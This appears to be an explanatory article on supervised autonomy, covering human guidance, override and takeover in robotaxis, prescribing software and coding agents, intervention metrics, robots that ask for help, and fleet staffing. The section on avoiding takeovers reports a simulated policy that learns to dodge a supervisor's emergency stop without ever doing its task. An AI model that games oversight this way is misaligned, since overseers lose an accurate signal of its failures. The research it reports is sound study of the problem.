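# Human guidance, override and takeover in supervised autonomy: what the frequency of intervention shows

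## Supervised autonomy and the three ways a human steps in

In supervised autonomy, a machine performs a task and a person is responsible for advising, correcting or replacing it when needed. Examples include a robotaxi that carries passengers with nobody at the wheel while control-room staff stand by to help, hospital software that proposes a drug dose for a doctor to accept or refuse, and a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code on its own while a developer watches. The operator of any such system can count how often a person stepped in. Companies quote these counts to show that their machines work, and regulators collect them to check. But a count means little unless the reader knows which kinds of intervention it includes, because "stepping in" covers acts as different as answering a question and grabbing a steering wheel.

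### Supervisory control

Engineers had the idea of supervised autonomy long before there were robotaxis. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and examined how the operator's work changes with the degree of automation. An operator on a ship can move such an arm by hand, joint by joint. In supervisory control, the operator instead programs the arm to unscrew a nut, watches it turn, and takes hold of the control stick if the grip slips.

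A few years later, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, gave a definition of supervisory control that still fits. People set the starting conditions for a computer, monitor it, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. It reads the sensors, works out a correction, moves the machinery and reads the sensors again without a person's involvement. Sheridan and Hennessy likened the computer to a knowledgeable member of staff. They also allowed a looser form, in which the computer turns general commands into detailed actions and gives the supervisor no immediate feedback. A coding agent that works through the night on one instruction would fit this looser form.

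Sheridan's *Automation* lists six functions of a supervisor: planning, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. A count of interventions covers only the fifth. A supervisor who watches closely for a whole shift and finds nothing to correct has a count of zero, the same as one who fell asleep.

### Consent and exception

Supervisory arrangements differ in what happens when the human doesn't respond. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if a human approves. Under management by exception, the machine announces an action or just begins it, and goes ahead unless someone stops it in time.

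The same prescribing software could work by consent or by exception. By consent, the doctor signs each proposed dose before the pharmacy sees it. By exception, the dose goes to the pharmacy after ten minutes unless the doctor cancels it. If the doctor leaves the desk, the consent design delays the dose, while the exception design could let a wrong dose through.

The choice between consent and exception also affects what can be counted. Consent produces a record of every proposal, accepted or declined, so refusals can be measured as a share of all proposals. Exception produces a record only when somebody objects. When nobody does, the supervisor may have agreed, been distracted or been absent. A hospital that switched from consent to exception would probably record fewer refusals even if its doctors' opinions stayed the same.

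Many machines mix the two. A robotaxi handles ordinary traffic without human approval, but it may stop in front of an object that looks too large to drive over and wait until a person confirms that it is an empty bag.

### Roles in an automated vehicle

Driving automation has the most carefully worked-out vocabulary for the jobs that humans and automated systems divide between them. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the J3016 standard maintained by the engineering association SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The levels depend largely on whether a human or the system does two jobs. The "dynamic driving task" is the steering, braking, watching and manoeuvre planning that a vehicle in traffic needs from moment to moment. The "fallback" is the response when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was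 designed for. Neither job includes choosing the destination.

A **driver** performs some or all of the driving task in real time. At Levels 1 and 2, the person behind the wheel remains the driver and must supervise the car continually, even while it handles the steering and speed. At Level 3, the system does all the driving and the person becomes a **fallback-ready user**, who must respond when the car issues a "request to intervene" or when something has plainly broken. SAE International says this requires receptivity but not monitoring, just as a person can become aware of a fire alarm without having been watching it. A fallback-ready user should feel a tyre burst, but isn't expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

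At Levels 4 and 5, the people on board are passengers, and the system must be able to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, without them. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) adds short descriptors for the levels. Human driving is "needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction" at Level 3 and "not needed to mitigate risk" at Level 4. SAE International warns that the descriptors do not replace the definitions.

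People outside the driver's seat can fill two further roles. A **remote assistant** gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle that has met a situation it cannot manage, and the vehicle keeps doing all the driving. A **remote driver** steers, brakes or accelerates. The distinction has little to do with distance. A person who stands beside a car and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself is a remote driver, because they watch for obstacles and stop the car by letting go. If someone in a control room draws a new path around a construction site, they are a remote assistant, because the vehicle still has to drive the path.

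A vehicle is Level 3 when its design relies on a person for the fallback, and remote driving can happen at either Level 3 or Level 4. An example in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) slightly oversimplifies this by tying the level to what the remote person does. If the person drives the vehicle through a passing manoeuvre, the vehicle is Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre, it is Level 4. But SAE International also describes a Level 4 delivery vehicle that suffers a failure, parks at the side of a campus road, and returns to its yard under a remote driver. It remains Level 4 because it reached the roadside without help.

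The industry has begun to treat remote assistance as a skilled occupation. In August 2026, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2026) issued a voluntary best practice for training remote assistants, qualifying them, measuring their performance and retraining them.

The system's design and the instructions to the user determine all these roles, regardless of what the user does. A driver who neglects the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver.

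### Guidance, override and takeover

Other fields have no shared vocabulary of this kind for road vehicles. When comparing a taxi with a hospital, what supervisors do matters more than their roles, and most of what they do falls into three types of action. **Guidance** is information or advice that a person gives while the machine keeps control of the task. In an **override**, a person decides to decline or reverse a machine's recommendation. In a **takeover**, a person performs the task in place of the machine.

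The three kinds of intervention differ in how they start. Guidance usually begins with a guidance request, which is a call for help that the machine sends, whether or not a person answers in time. An override begins with a recommendation that the person dislikes. A takeover can begin when the machine raises an alert or when the person acts unprompted.

The three interventions differ in who controls the task afterwards. The machine keeps control after guidance, and the person has it after a takeover. In an override, the person settles the disputed step, and the machine carries on with the rest or goes on making recommendations. A person who wants control does not always get it immediately. A Level 3 driving system disengages as soon as the user asks, but SAE International lets Level 4 and 5 systems delay, and their designers may prevent the user from performing the fallback at all if that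 reduces the risk of a crash.

The time a person has to respond depends on their role. A remote assistant who looks at a stopped vehicle's cameras may have a minute or more, depending on the traffic behind it. A fallback-ready user has much less. SAE International requires only that a Level 3 system keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it issues a takeover request. In *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated motorway traffic and gave ten seconds as a typical allowance. If the driver has not taken over by then, the car brakes to a stop at a steady 3 metres per second squared. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), the car travels 300 metres in those ten seconds and another 150 metres while braking.

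*What would have happened otherwise?* This question is the hardest of the four to answer and matters most for safety. In the simulated case, the car would have been stationary on a motorway. SAE International accepts a stop within the lane of travel as a possible minimal risk condition, but such a stop can itself cause harm. In March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis halted suddenly in the streets of Wuhan. According to ABC Color's *China regulará los vehículos autónomos para garantizar que operen con seguridad* (2026), a "system error" caused the halt, which trapped passengers in the cars for a time and disrupted traffic but caused no crashes or injuries.

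The table gives the answers. Two of the robotaxi examples, the bag and the return to the yard, are based on cases from SAE International. The other examples are invented.

| | Guidance | Override | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange | Usually the machine, with a guidance request | The machine recommends and the person objects | Either side |
| Who controls the task afterwards | The machine | The person for the disputed step, the machine for the rest | The person |
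| How long the person has | Often a minute or more, while the machine waits | No fixed limit under consent; a set window under exception | Seconds if the machine is in motion; longer if it has stopped |
| What would have happened otherwise | The machine waits or gives up | Nothing under consent; the action goes ahead under exception | A stop, an accident, or no harm at all |
| Robotaxi | An assistant tells the stopped vehicle that the object ahead is an empty bag | An assistant rejects the detour that the vehicle proposes | A remote driver brings a failed vehicle back to its yard |
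| Prescribing system | A doctor supplies a missing body weight and the software works out the dose | A doctor refuses the recommended dose | A doctor abandons the software and works out the whole prescription |
| Coding agent | A developer tells the agent which of two libraries to use | A developer refuses a command that would delete a folder | A developer halts the agent and writes the fix |

Some interventions are hard to assign to a single category. A developer who refuses a command and types "archive the folder instead" has both overridden and guided the agent, and the log may record this as one entry or two. A developer who presses stop and leaves has overridden the agent's decision to continue, but this becomes a takeover only when a person does the work. Comparing two systems requires knowing how each log records such cases.

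### Forced, precautionary and missed

In a **forced takeover**, a person takes control because the machine cannot continue safely. In a **precautionary takeover**, the person takes control although the machine might have continued safely. Forced takeovers are evidence about the machine's limits, while precautionary ones are at least as much evidence about the person, who may be prudent, nervous or new to the job.

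Who acted first doesn't show whether a takeover was forced. When a tyre bursts on a Level 3 car, the fallback-ready user may feel the car pull to one side and take the wheel, perhaps before any alert, but the takeover is still forced. Conversely, some Level 3 cars can pull over by themselves when there is a clear shoulder beside them, so a driver who answers a request there may have done something the car could have managed alone. Counts of forced takeovers also include routine handovers. A system for motorway traffic jams has to hand control back to the driver whenever the traffic clears. That takeover is forced under the definition because the car is leaving the conditions it was designed for, even though nothing has gone wrong.

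Published definitions often combine the two. Xu and colleagues define a disengagement as an exit from automated mode in which the driver must intervene, either because the system has detected a malfunction or "for safety considerations". Both a sensor failure and a driver's unease about a lorry would qualify. In most precautionary cases, nobody learns what the machine would have done, because the person acted first.

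A **missed intervention** is a case in which the person should have stepped in but did not. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes an apparently clear example. In October 2025, a Changan car in driving-assist mode on an expressway in Jiangxi Province failed to detect a broken-down semi-trailer in its lane. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The collision killed a family of three, and the official investigation named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the main causes. If the driver never touched the controls, a takeover log for that trip has no entry for the moment when the driver most needed to take over.

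Whether someone should have stepped in depends on their role. The driver of a car with assist features has to watch the road, so failing to see the trailer was a missed intervention. It would not have been one for a passenger in a Level 4 taxi, who isn't responsible for watching the road. Under management by consent, a missed intervention is recorded, but as an approval. A doctor who approves a wrong dose without checking it therefore looks the same in the records as one who checked a correct dose.

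### One day's log

An invented example shows how much the intervention rate depends on what is counted. Ten test robotaxis drive 1,000 miles in one day and complete 200 trips. Each has a safety driver on board who can take the wheel, and a remote assistant in an office answers guidance requests. A disengagement here is any exit from automated mode in a test vehicle, regardless of who caused it or why.

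| What happened | Times | Guidance requests | Answered requests | Disengagements | Forced takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle sends a request, the assistant answers, the vehicle drives on | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicle sends a request, and the obstruction clears before anyone answers | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicle sends a request, nobody answers, and the safety driver drives out of the blocked lane | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
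| A fault warning appears and the safety driver takes the wheel | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety driver brakes for a pedestrian to whom the vehicle might have yielded | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Safety driver switches automated mode off at the depot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **50** | **40** | **30** | **12** | **4** |

Intervention rates for the same vehicles on the same day can differ tenfold, depending on which events count as interventions. The company could accurately report one forced takeover in 250 miles, and a critic one request for help in 25 miles, or one every five trips. Counting answered requests gives one intervention in about 33 miles, and counting disengagements gives one in about 83.

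The counts in these columns are open to argument. Under the definition that Xu and colleagues use, the three switch-offs at the depot would not count, and disengagements would fall from 12 to 9. California, which requires companies that test there to report their disengagements, words its definition differently. A strict analyst might also argue that the two vehicles in blocked lanes were already stationary and therefore safe, so that only the two fault warnings forced a takeover. That would make the gap between requests and forced takeovers twentyfold. After Wuhan, it is hard to accept that a vehicle is safe merely because it has stopped, but the definition leaves this open.

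The table does not include another incident from that day, in which a vehicle cut in front of a cyclist while the safety driver was looking at a phone. The cyclist swerved onto the pavement and was unhurt.

### Why the same count can mean different things

Settling on one definition of intervention removes one source of confusion. A harder problem is that the frequency of intervention depends on at least four things at once: how competent the machine is, how readily it requests help, how ready the person is to act, and how difficult the work is.

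Suppose the next day's log has 20 guidance requests instead of 40 over the same 1,000 miles. The engineers may have improved the software, or they may have changed the threshold for sending a request, so that a vehicle now proceeds without guidance in cases where it used to request it. The streets may also have been empty because it was Sunday. A person's readiness to intervene mainly affects the number of takeovers. A new safety driver who distrusts the car brakes for every pedestrian, but six months later the same driver may brake for very few, even if the car hasn't changed.

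A little arithmetic shows how completely this can hide a machine's faults. Let *N* be the number of awkward situations in a day that remote advice did not settle, and *p* the share of them that the machine could not get through safely alone. Let *h* be the share of those dangerous situations in which the person steps in, and *a* the share of the harmless ones in which the person steps in anyway. Then:

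takeovers = *N* × [*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *a*]

missed interventions = *N* × *p* × (1 − *h*)

Suppose the machine meets 100 awkward situations and can't handle 5 of them. An alert safety driver takes over in 4 of those 5, and also takes over unnecessarily in 5 of the other 95. That makes nine takeovers, four forced and five precautionary, as in the log above. The one missed intervention is the case of the cyclist.

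If the machine were twice as bad, 10 of the 100 situations would be beyond it, and safety drivers who were half as attentive would catch 4 of those 10. If they also stepped in needlessly in 5 of the other 90, the log would again contain nine takeovers, four forced and five precautionary, but the number of missed interventions would have risen from one to six. To tell the two fleets apart, an investigator would need evidence from outside the log, such as crash reports or video of the moments when nobody touched the wheel.

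## How a system decides when to ask for help

The designers of a machine choose when it sends a guidance request, and a comparison of costs shows how they might choose. Let *p* be the chance that the machine errs if it carries on alone, and *q* the chance that it errs with help. An error causes a loss *L*, and each request costs *c*, which covers the helper's time and the delay. Carrying on alone costs *pL* on average, while asking costs *qL* + *c*. Asking is the cheaper choice when

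(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose *p* is 0.02, *q* is 0.005 and *L* is 1,000. Help is then worth 0.015 × 1,000 = 15. The machine should ask if a request costs 10 but carry on alone if it costs 20, even though its competence is the same in both cases.

Over 1,000 situations like this one, the system would make 1,000 requests at the lower cost and none at the higher. The expected number of errors would rise from 5 to 20. By the rule's own standard, the system is right not to ask at the higher cost, because the requests would cost 20,000 in total and prevent losses of only 15,000. But the fall in requests would not mean that the system had improved.

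The other terms also affect the number of requests. Better training for helpers lowers *q* and makes more requests worthwhile, so a fleet may ask more often after its helpers improve. The same comparison applies when a Waymo robotaxi seeks confirmation of what it sees or a coding agent sends a clarifying question. In practice *c* isn't constant, since it is higher when the helper is busy.

Few machines calculate this formula explicitly. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) comes close, describing an exploring robot that learns to ask only when help is likely to improve its progress. The robot estimates this from its recent movements and the results of earlier requests, and it has to allow for factors it cannot observe directly, including the operator's expertise. Such a robot could reasonably send fewer requests to a novice than to an expert.

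### Calibration

A machine can only estimate *p*. Its estimates are calibrated if they match how often it errs, so that when it estimates a 2% chance of error, it errs about 2% of the time.

Now suppose that the true chance of error is 20% but the machine estimates it at 1%. It calculates the value of help as (0.01 − 0.005) × 1,000 = 5, so it does not ask even when a request costs only 10. The real value of help is 195. An accurate estimate would have prompted a request, and a person could have caught the mistake. An overconfident machine therefore fails to ask for help with the mistakes it makes confidently, and its request log does not show this failure. An underconfident machine sends needless requests, which are a nuisance but do appear in the log.

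A useful machine needs estimates of its chance of error that are right on average and that also distinguish hard cases from easy ones. Suppose it never errs in 900 easy cases and errs 20% of the time in 100 hard ones, so its overall error rate is 2%. If it reports a 2% chance of error in all 1,000 cases, it is perfectly calibrated. But if an error is 20 times as bad as a request for help, it never asks, and it makes about 20 errors. A machine that could tell the hard cases from the easy ones would ask 100 times and make fewer than one error on average.

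### Asking when several actions remain plausible

Large language models are often confident when they are wrong, so their raw confidence is a poor basis for deciding when to ask for help. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) addressed this with a system called KnowNo. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that converts unreliable confidence scores into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. In one of their examples, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

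1. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds option E, which stands for anything not listed.
2. The language model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter becomes that option's score.
3. Before deployment, the researchers collect 400 example scenarios and mark the correct option in each. For every scenario they calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The result is high when the model favoured a wrong answer.
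4. They sort the 400 results and pick a cut-off that depends on the success rate they want. For 85%, the basic formula picks the 341st smallest. If that value were 0.9, any option with a probability of at least 0.1 would count as plausible.
5. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every plausible option. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right option or halts the robot if the right one is missing.

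With that cut-off, if the model gave the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, both options would remain and the robot would ask for help. If it gave the plastic bowl 0.95, only that option would remain and the robot would go ahead.

The correct option cleared the cut-off in about 85% of the calibration scenarios, so it should do so about as often in new scenarios from the same mix. Ren and colleagues make the cut-off slightly more lenient, which keeps more options, in case the 400 calibration scenarios were an unlucky sample. For a task with several steps, they score the whole sequence by the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct action at any step. The method doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate, because a model with poor scores gets a more lenient cut-off, so it keeps more options and asks for help more often.

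In the kitchen trials, with a target of 85%, the robot asked for help in 67% of trials. A simpler method, which adds up the model's uncalibrated probabilities until they pass a set total, needed help in 81% of trials to choose the right plan equally often. Without help, the robot chose the right plan only 62% of the time. When the researchers substituted GPT-3.5, a weaker model with a bias towards options D and E, the help rate rose to 86% and the system still met its target, though they did not run that version on the physical robot. These rates are high partly because the researchers made the instructions ambiguous on purpose.

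In that comparison, the number of requests is some evidence of competence because both models had to reach the same success rate. It is much weaker evidence when the target varies. When Ren and colleagues lowered the permitted failure rate from 25% to 1% in simulation, the same model asked for more and more help. The frequency also depends on whether requests are counted by step or by trial. A robot arm that sorted toy food asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

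The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes the scene properly, and that the robot can physically do what it has chosen. In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. The method also leaves out *L*, so it applies the same target to the metal bowl in the microwave and the wrong can of drink. Most people would want the robot to ask about the bowl at a much lower level of doubt.

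Later work has tried to reduce unnecessary requests for help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) attributes them to poor confidence scores. Conformal prediction can compensate for these scores only by keeping so many options that the robot asks too often. The paper instead has the model first list what the person might have meant, with a probability for each meaning, and then evaluate the possible actions against those meanings. This reduced the model's overconfidence and how often the robot asked for help.

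Other successors deal with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. These models make a long series of small decisions, and a slightly doubtful movement may matter only because of where it leaves the arm several seconds later. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a separate network to recognise patterns of uncertainty over time and request help. In its tests, conformal prediction was useful mainly as a baseline for diagnosis. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps the idea of a statistical guarantee but calibrates the asking threshold on complete attempts at a task, so the threshold depends on whether the robot finished the job, which is closer to what an operator cares about.

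### Asking within a budget

KnowNo fixes a success rate and lets the number of requests vary. The opposite arrangement, which fixes the number of requests, comes from research on imitation learning, in which a robot learns to copy human demonstrations. When a robot only copies recordings, a small error tends to take it into a situation that no demonstration covers, where it makes a larger error. A family of methods called DAgger addresses this by collecting the expert's actions in the situations that the robot itself gets into.

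In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a person watches the robot and takes over whenever it seems to be heading for trouble. The researchers used this method to teach a car to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. Each time the expert took the wheel, they recorded the car's "doubt", meaning how much its several neural networks disagreed. They then averaged the doubt over the last quarter of these takeovers to set a threshold for how much was too much, which a designer would otherwise have to guess. The drawback is that someone must watch all the time, and Kelly and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable where an expert cannot spot danger and react quickly.

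In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot decides when to hand control to a person. It does so when its situation is either novel or risky. It measures novelty by the disagreement among several copies of its control program, each trained on a different sample of the demonstrations. It measures risk as 1 minus its estimated chance of completing the task from its current position. Risk matters because a familiar situation can still be difficult, as when a robot has to lower a ring over a peg with little room for error.

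The user sets a budget, in this case 1% of time steps. The program then sets each threshold so that only the top 1% of scores from situations the robot has already met exceed it. The robot takes back control once its chosen action is close to the person's and its risk score has fallen below the median. This test is stricter than the one for asking, which makes takeovers longer and reduces the number of switches.

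In a simulated peg task, the robot asked for help because of novelty at 1.15% of steps and because of risk at 0.79%. Hoque and colleagues describe both rates as roughly within budget, but each threshold has its own 1% budget, so the total was 1.94%, almost twice what the user entered. The robot ranked the situations, and the user's figure determined how many of them led to a request. If engineers kept resetting the thresholds this way as the robot improved, it would keep asking at about the same rate.

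The table compares four training methods on the peg task. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are earlier methods in which the robot asks for help when it expects its action to differ from the person's. Takeovers and human actions are averaged over successful episodes.

| Method | Who decides | Takeovers per episode | Human actions per episode | Success alone after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 |
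| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 |
| HG-DAgger | Human | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 |

ThriftyDAgger had the fewest takeovers and the best final result, but it needed more than twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger because each takeover lasted much longer. This reduces the supervisor's burden only if switching attention takes more effort than the extra actions, as Hoque and colleagues assume. They tested this with ten people who each supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game when no robot needed help. With ThriftyDAgger, participants found 33 pairs on average, against 21 with LazyDAgger, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks against 5.1. The differences are large, although the sample is small.

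*AutoIntervene* (2026) automates the switch from robot to human control and back. According to the paper, operators who return control by pressing a button tend to keep it after the robot has recovered, so the recordings include stretches the robot could already manage, which dilute the useful part. After two rounds of training with automatic switching, the mean success rate across seven tasks had risen by 49.1 percentage points.

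### Learning from takeovers

Once a robot trains on human takeovers, researchers use the intervention rate as a measure of progress and expect it to fall. In the HG-DAgger driving experiment, the final round of training produced fewer human corrections than planned because the car stayed out of unsafe situations.

HG-DAgger learns only from what the expert does after taking over. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) also learns from the decision to take over, on the reasoning that a mistake is easier to notice than to correct. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash shows that something was wrong, but the car should not simply learn to brake that late and that hard. RLIF uses reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. The step just before a takeover earns −1 and every other step earns 0, so nobody has to define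 success at the task. In simulation, the takeover rate fell as the robot improved. A real robot arm under human supervision learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with 100% success in six rounds, or about 20 minutes.

The clearest fall in intervention rate comes from HIL-SERL, a system that learns jobs such as inserting a memory card or assembling a car dashboard from human corrections and a reward for completing the task. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the system, defines the intervention rate as the share of time steps in an episode during which a person had control. This rate fell to 0% on the tasks plotted. Most tasks took one to two and a half hours of training, and the timing belt took six. With HG-DAgger and a comparable amount of human correction, the rate did not fall consistently.

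That curve declines partly because the operators in the HIL-SERL experiments followed instructions to intervene often at first and less as the robot got better. The success rate during training is also misleading, because a rescued attempt counts as a success. The conclusive evidence comes from a separate test without human help, in which the trained robots succeeded in all 100 trials on almost every task, while the imitation-learning baselines averaged 49.7%. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which compares a more recent method with both HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger, also includes tests of the finished robot without human intervention.

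Newer robot models use takeovers to improve a policy (the program that chooses the robot's actions) that already works fairly well. *RaC* (2025) separates each takeover into a recovery, in which the person brings the robot back to a familiar position, and a correction, in which the person shows how to do the next part. Over four rounds, people controlled the robot less as it improved. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) leaves the original policy unchanged and uses past takeovers to steer it. Across four tasks, the first ten recorded episodes raised mean success from 69% to 78.5%. Fifty raised it to 90.5%, but the last ten added only 1.5 points. Corrections have diminishing returns, so training has not necessarily failed when a robot learns less from each takeover.

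### Silence as approval

RLIF gives the same reward, zero, to a step that the supervisor judged acceptable and to one that the supervisor never saw. In the invented robotaxi log, the safety drivers took over nine times, five of them unnecessarily, and did not intervene when a robotaxi cut in front of a cyclist. A program trained on this log with RLIF would receive nine penalties, five of them for harmless behaviour, and none for its most dangerous manoeuvre. With the worse machine and the less attentive drivers, the program would again receive nine penalties, but six dangerous manoeuvres would go unpenalised.

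RLIF works with imperfect supervisors as long as they are more likely to step in when the robot does something bad. Luo and colleagues tested how much this timing matters by simulating an expert who intervened at random. Nearly all the information came from the timing. On a walking task with a very poor expert, the robot scored 103 (where 100 is the reference expert's level) when the interventions followed its mistakes and 19 when they were random.

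Real people fall somewhere in between. *Q-OIL* (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when progress stalled, so not intervening meant that the robot was making progress, not that they approved of each action. Their corrections were often poor. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, depending on the participant and the task.

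Operators sometimes don't intervene even when the robot is failing. The written procedure in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) tells them to leave the robot alone after it has gone badly off course and let it explore until time runs out, because it learns from exploring. They should take over from the start and demonstrate the whole task only after five failed episodes in a row. A method that treated non-intervention as approval would therefore count some of the robot's worst behavior as good, and a low intervention count would partly reflect the procedure.

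### Avoiding the takeover instead of the error

A robot that loses reward for takeovers learns to avoid them, and it can do so without learning its task, even if its supervisor is perfectly attentive. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) showed this in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* with a simulated spacecraft that had to land. A simulated supervisor pressed an emergency stop whenever the craft came down too fast near the ground. A craft trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, so it no longer triggered the stop but also never landed.

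Their explanation depends on how many policies the supervisor would leave uninterrupted. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy goes uninterrupted, so learning to avoid interventions amounts to learning the task. If the supervisor stops only one bad action, a great many policies go uninterrupted, and most of them may be useless. People often resemble the second supervisor, intervening quickly near an obvious danger but less readily elsewhere.

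The remedy that Pronovost and colleagues propose, called RIFT, starts from an earlier policy that already has some idea of the task. The robot still loses reward for each intervention, but it also loses reward for departing from the earlier policy:

reward = −(intervention) − *ω* × (departure from the earlier policy)

Here *ω* sets how strongly the earlier policy constrains the robot. With this change the craft learned to land. RIFT also coped better than RLIF when the emergency stop was delayed, as it would be by a human's reaction time. RIFT depends on the earlier policy, however. When the researchers built one that had learned only to avoid interventions, its success rate of nearly 50% hardly changed. All the supervisors in these experiments were simulated, so the method has not yet been tested with people, who may get bored, change their minds or look away.

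## How much guidance a fleet needs and how many people must give it

A robotaxi company that employed one remote assistant per vehicle would save little on drivers' wages, so companies share each assistant among many vehicles. The number of vehicles one assistant can support depends on how often each vehicle needs help and how long the help takes. It also depends on how often several vehicles need help at once, which averages of frequency and duration don't show.

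### Attention demand and fan-out

Robotics researchers worked on this problem well before robotaxis carried passengers. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich described a robot's need for attention with two durations. **Neglect time** (NT) is how long the robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. **Interaction time** (IT) is how long a person must then spend on it to get it working properly again. Together they give the **robot attention demand**, the share of one person's time that one robot takes up:

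RAD = IT / (IT + NT)

**Fan-out** is the number of such robots that one person can look after:

FO = 1 / RAD = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a delivery robot can run unattended for 14.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help. Each cycle lasts 15 minutes, the attention demand is one thirtieth, and the fan-out is 30. If engineers doubled the neglect time to 29 minutes, the fan-out would rise to 59. It would also rise to 59 if they kept the robot the same but gave the assistant a better screen that cut the interaction time to 15 seconds. A company that needs fewer assistants per robot may therefore have improved only its screens.

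Jacob Crandall, who worked with Olsen and Goodrich, later treated neglect time as measurable. An experimenter leaves the robot unattended, records how its performance declines, and notes when it falls below the acceptable level. Neglect time is shorter in a cluttered building or under a stricter performance standard, so a fan-out figure holds only for the setting and standard under which it was obtained.

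The formula also assumes that the robots take turns, each needing help just as the assistant finishes with the one before. In practice an assistant needs time to make sense of a new scene after switching robots, and when two robots need help at once, one of them stands idle. Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied operators of several drones, added this waiting time (WT) to the formula in 2008:

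FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If the delivery robot loses 15 seconds while the assistant works out what is happening and another 15 in a queue, its fan-out falls from 30 to about 15. Cummings and Mitchell also counted the time before a person notices that a machine has a problem. A robotaxi avoids most of that delay if it detects the problem itself and requests guidance.

Waiting times grow quickly as assistants get busier. Suppose ten assistants share requests that arrive at random and take 30 seconds each on average. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives an average wait of 0.2 seconds if the assistants are busy half the time. The wait rises to 6 seconds if they are busy 80% of the time, and to about 50 seconds at 95%. An operator that wants quick answers therefore has to pay assistants for some idle time in every shift.

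### Seventy agents and three thousand vehicles

In February 2026, Waymo reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles (*Advice, not control*, 2026). That is roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles in the fleet. The vehicles drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week.

With 70 agents on duty, there are about 43 vehicles per agent. Over the 168 hours in a week, those agents supply 11,760 agent-hours, and the fleet drives about 340 miles and completes 34 rides per agent-hour. The 70 are only the people on shift, though Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare For Waymo's Fleet* mistakes them for the whole remote staff. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Each request goes to whichever agent is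 free, and that agent then moves on to another vehicle, so no agent watches over a fixed group of 43 cars.

If 70 agents can keep up with 3,000 vehicles, each vehicle needs on average at most one forty-third of an agent's time, or 84 seconds per hour. The number of requests this allows depends on how long an answer takes. If we assume 30 seconds, an agent who never paused could give 120 answers an hour, and all 70 together could give one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives. Real agents pause, and the true answering time could be much shorter or longer. The table shows how many miles the fleet would drive per answered request under various assumptions.

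| Time per answer | Agents always busy | Agents busy half the time | Agents busy a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.9 miles | 1.9 miles | 9.4 miles |
| 30 seconds | 2.8 miles | 5.7 miles | 28 miles |
| 60 seconds | 5.7 miles | 11 miles | 57 miles |

The highest figure is sixty times the lowest, so the staffing bounds the true rate only loosely. It does rule out an answered request every half mile, unless agents spend about five seconds on each. It is also hard to see how people could be secretly steering these cars, since each person would have to steer 43 of them, or 20 if half the fleet were parked. But the same staffing figures could be accurate whether vehicles got an answer every two miles or every fifty.

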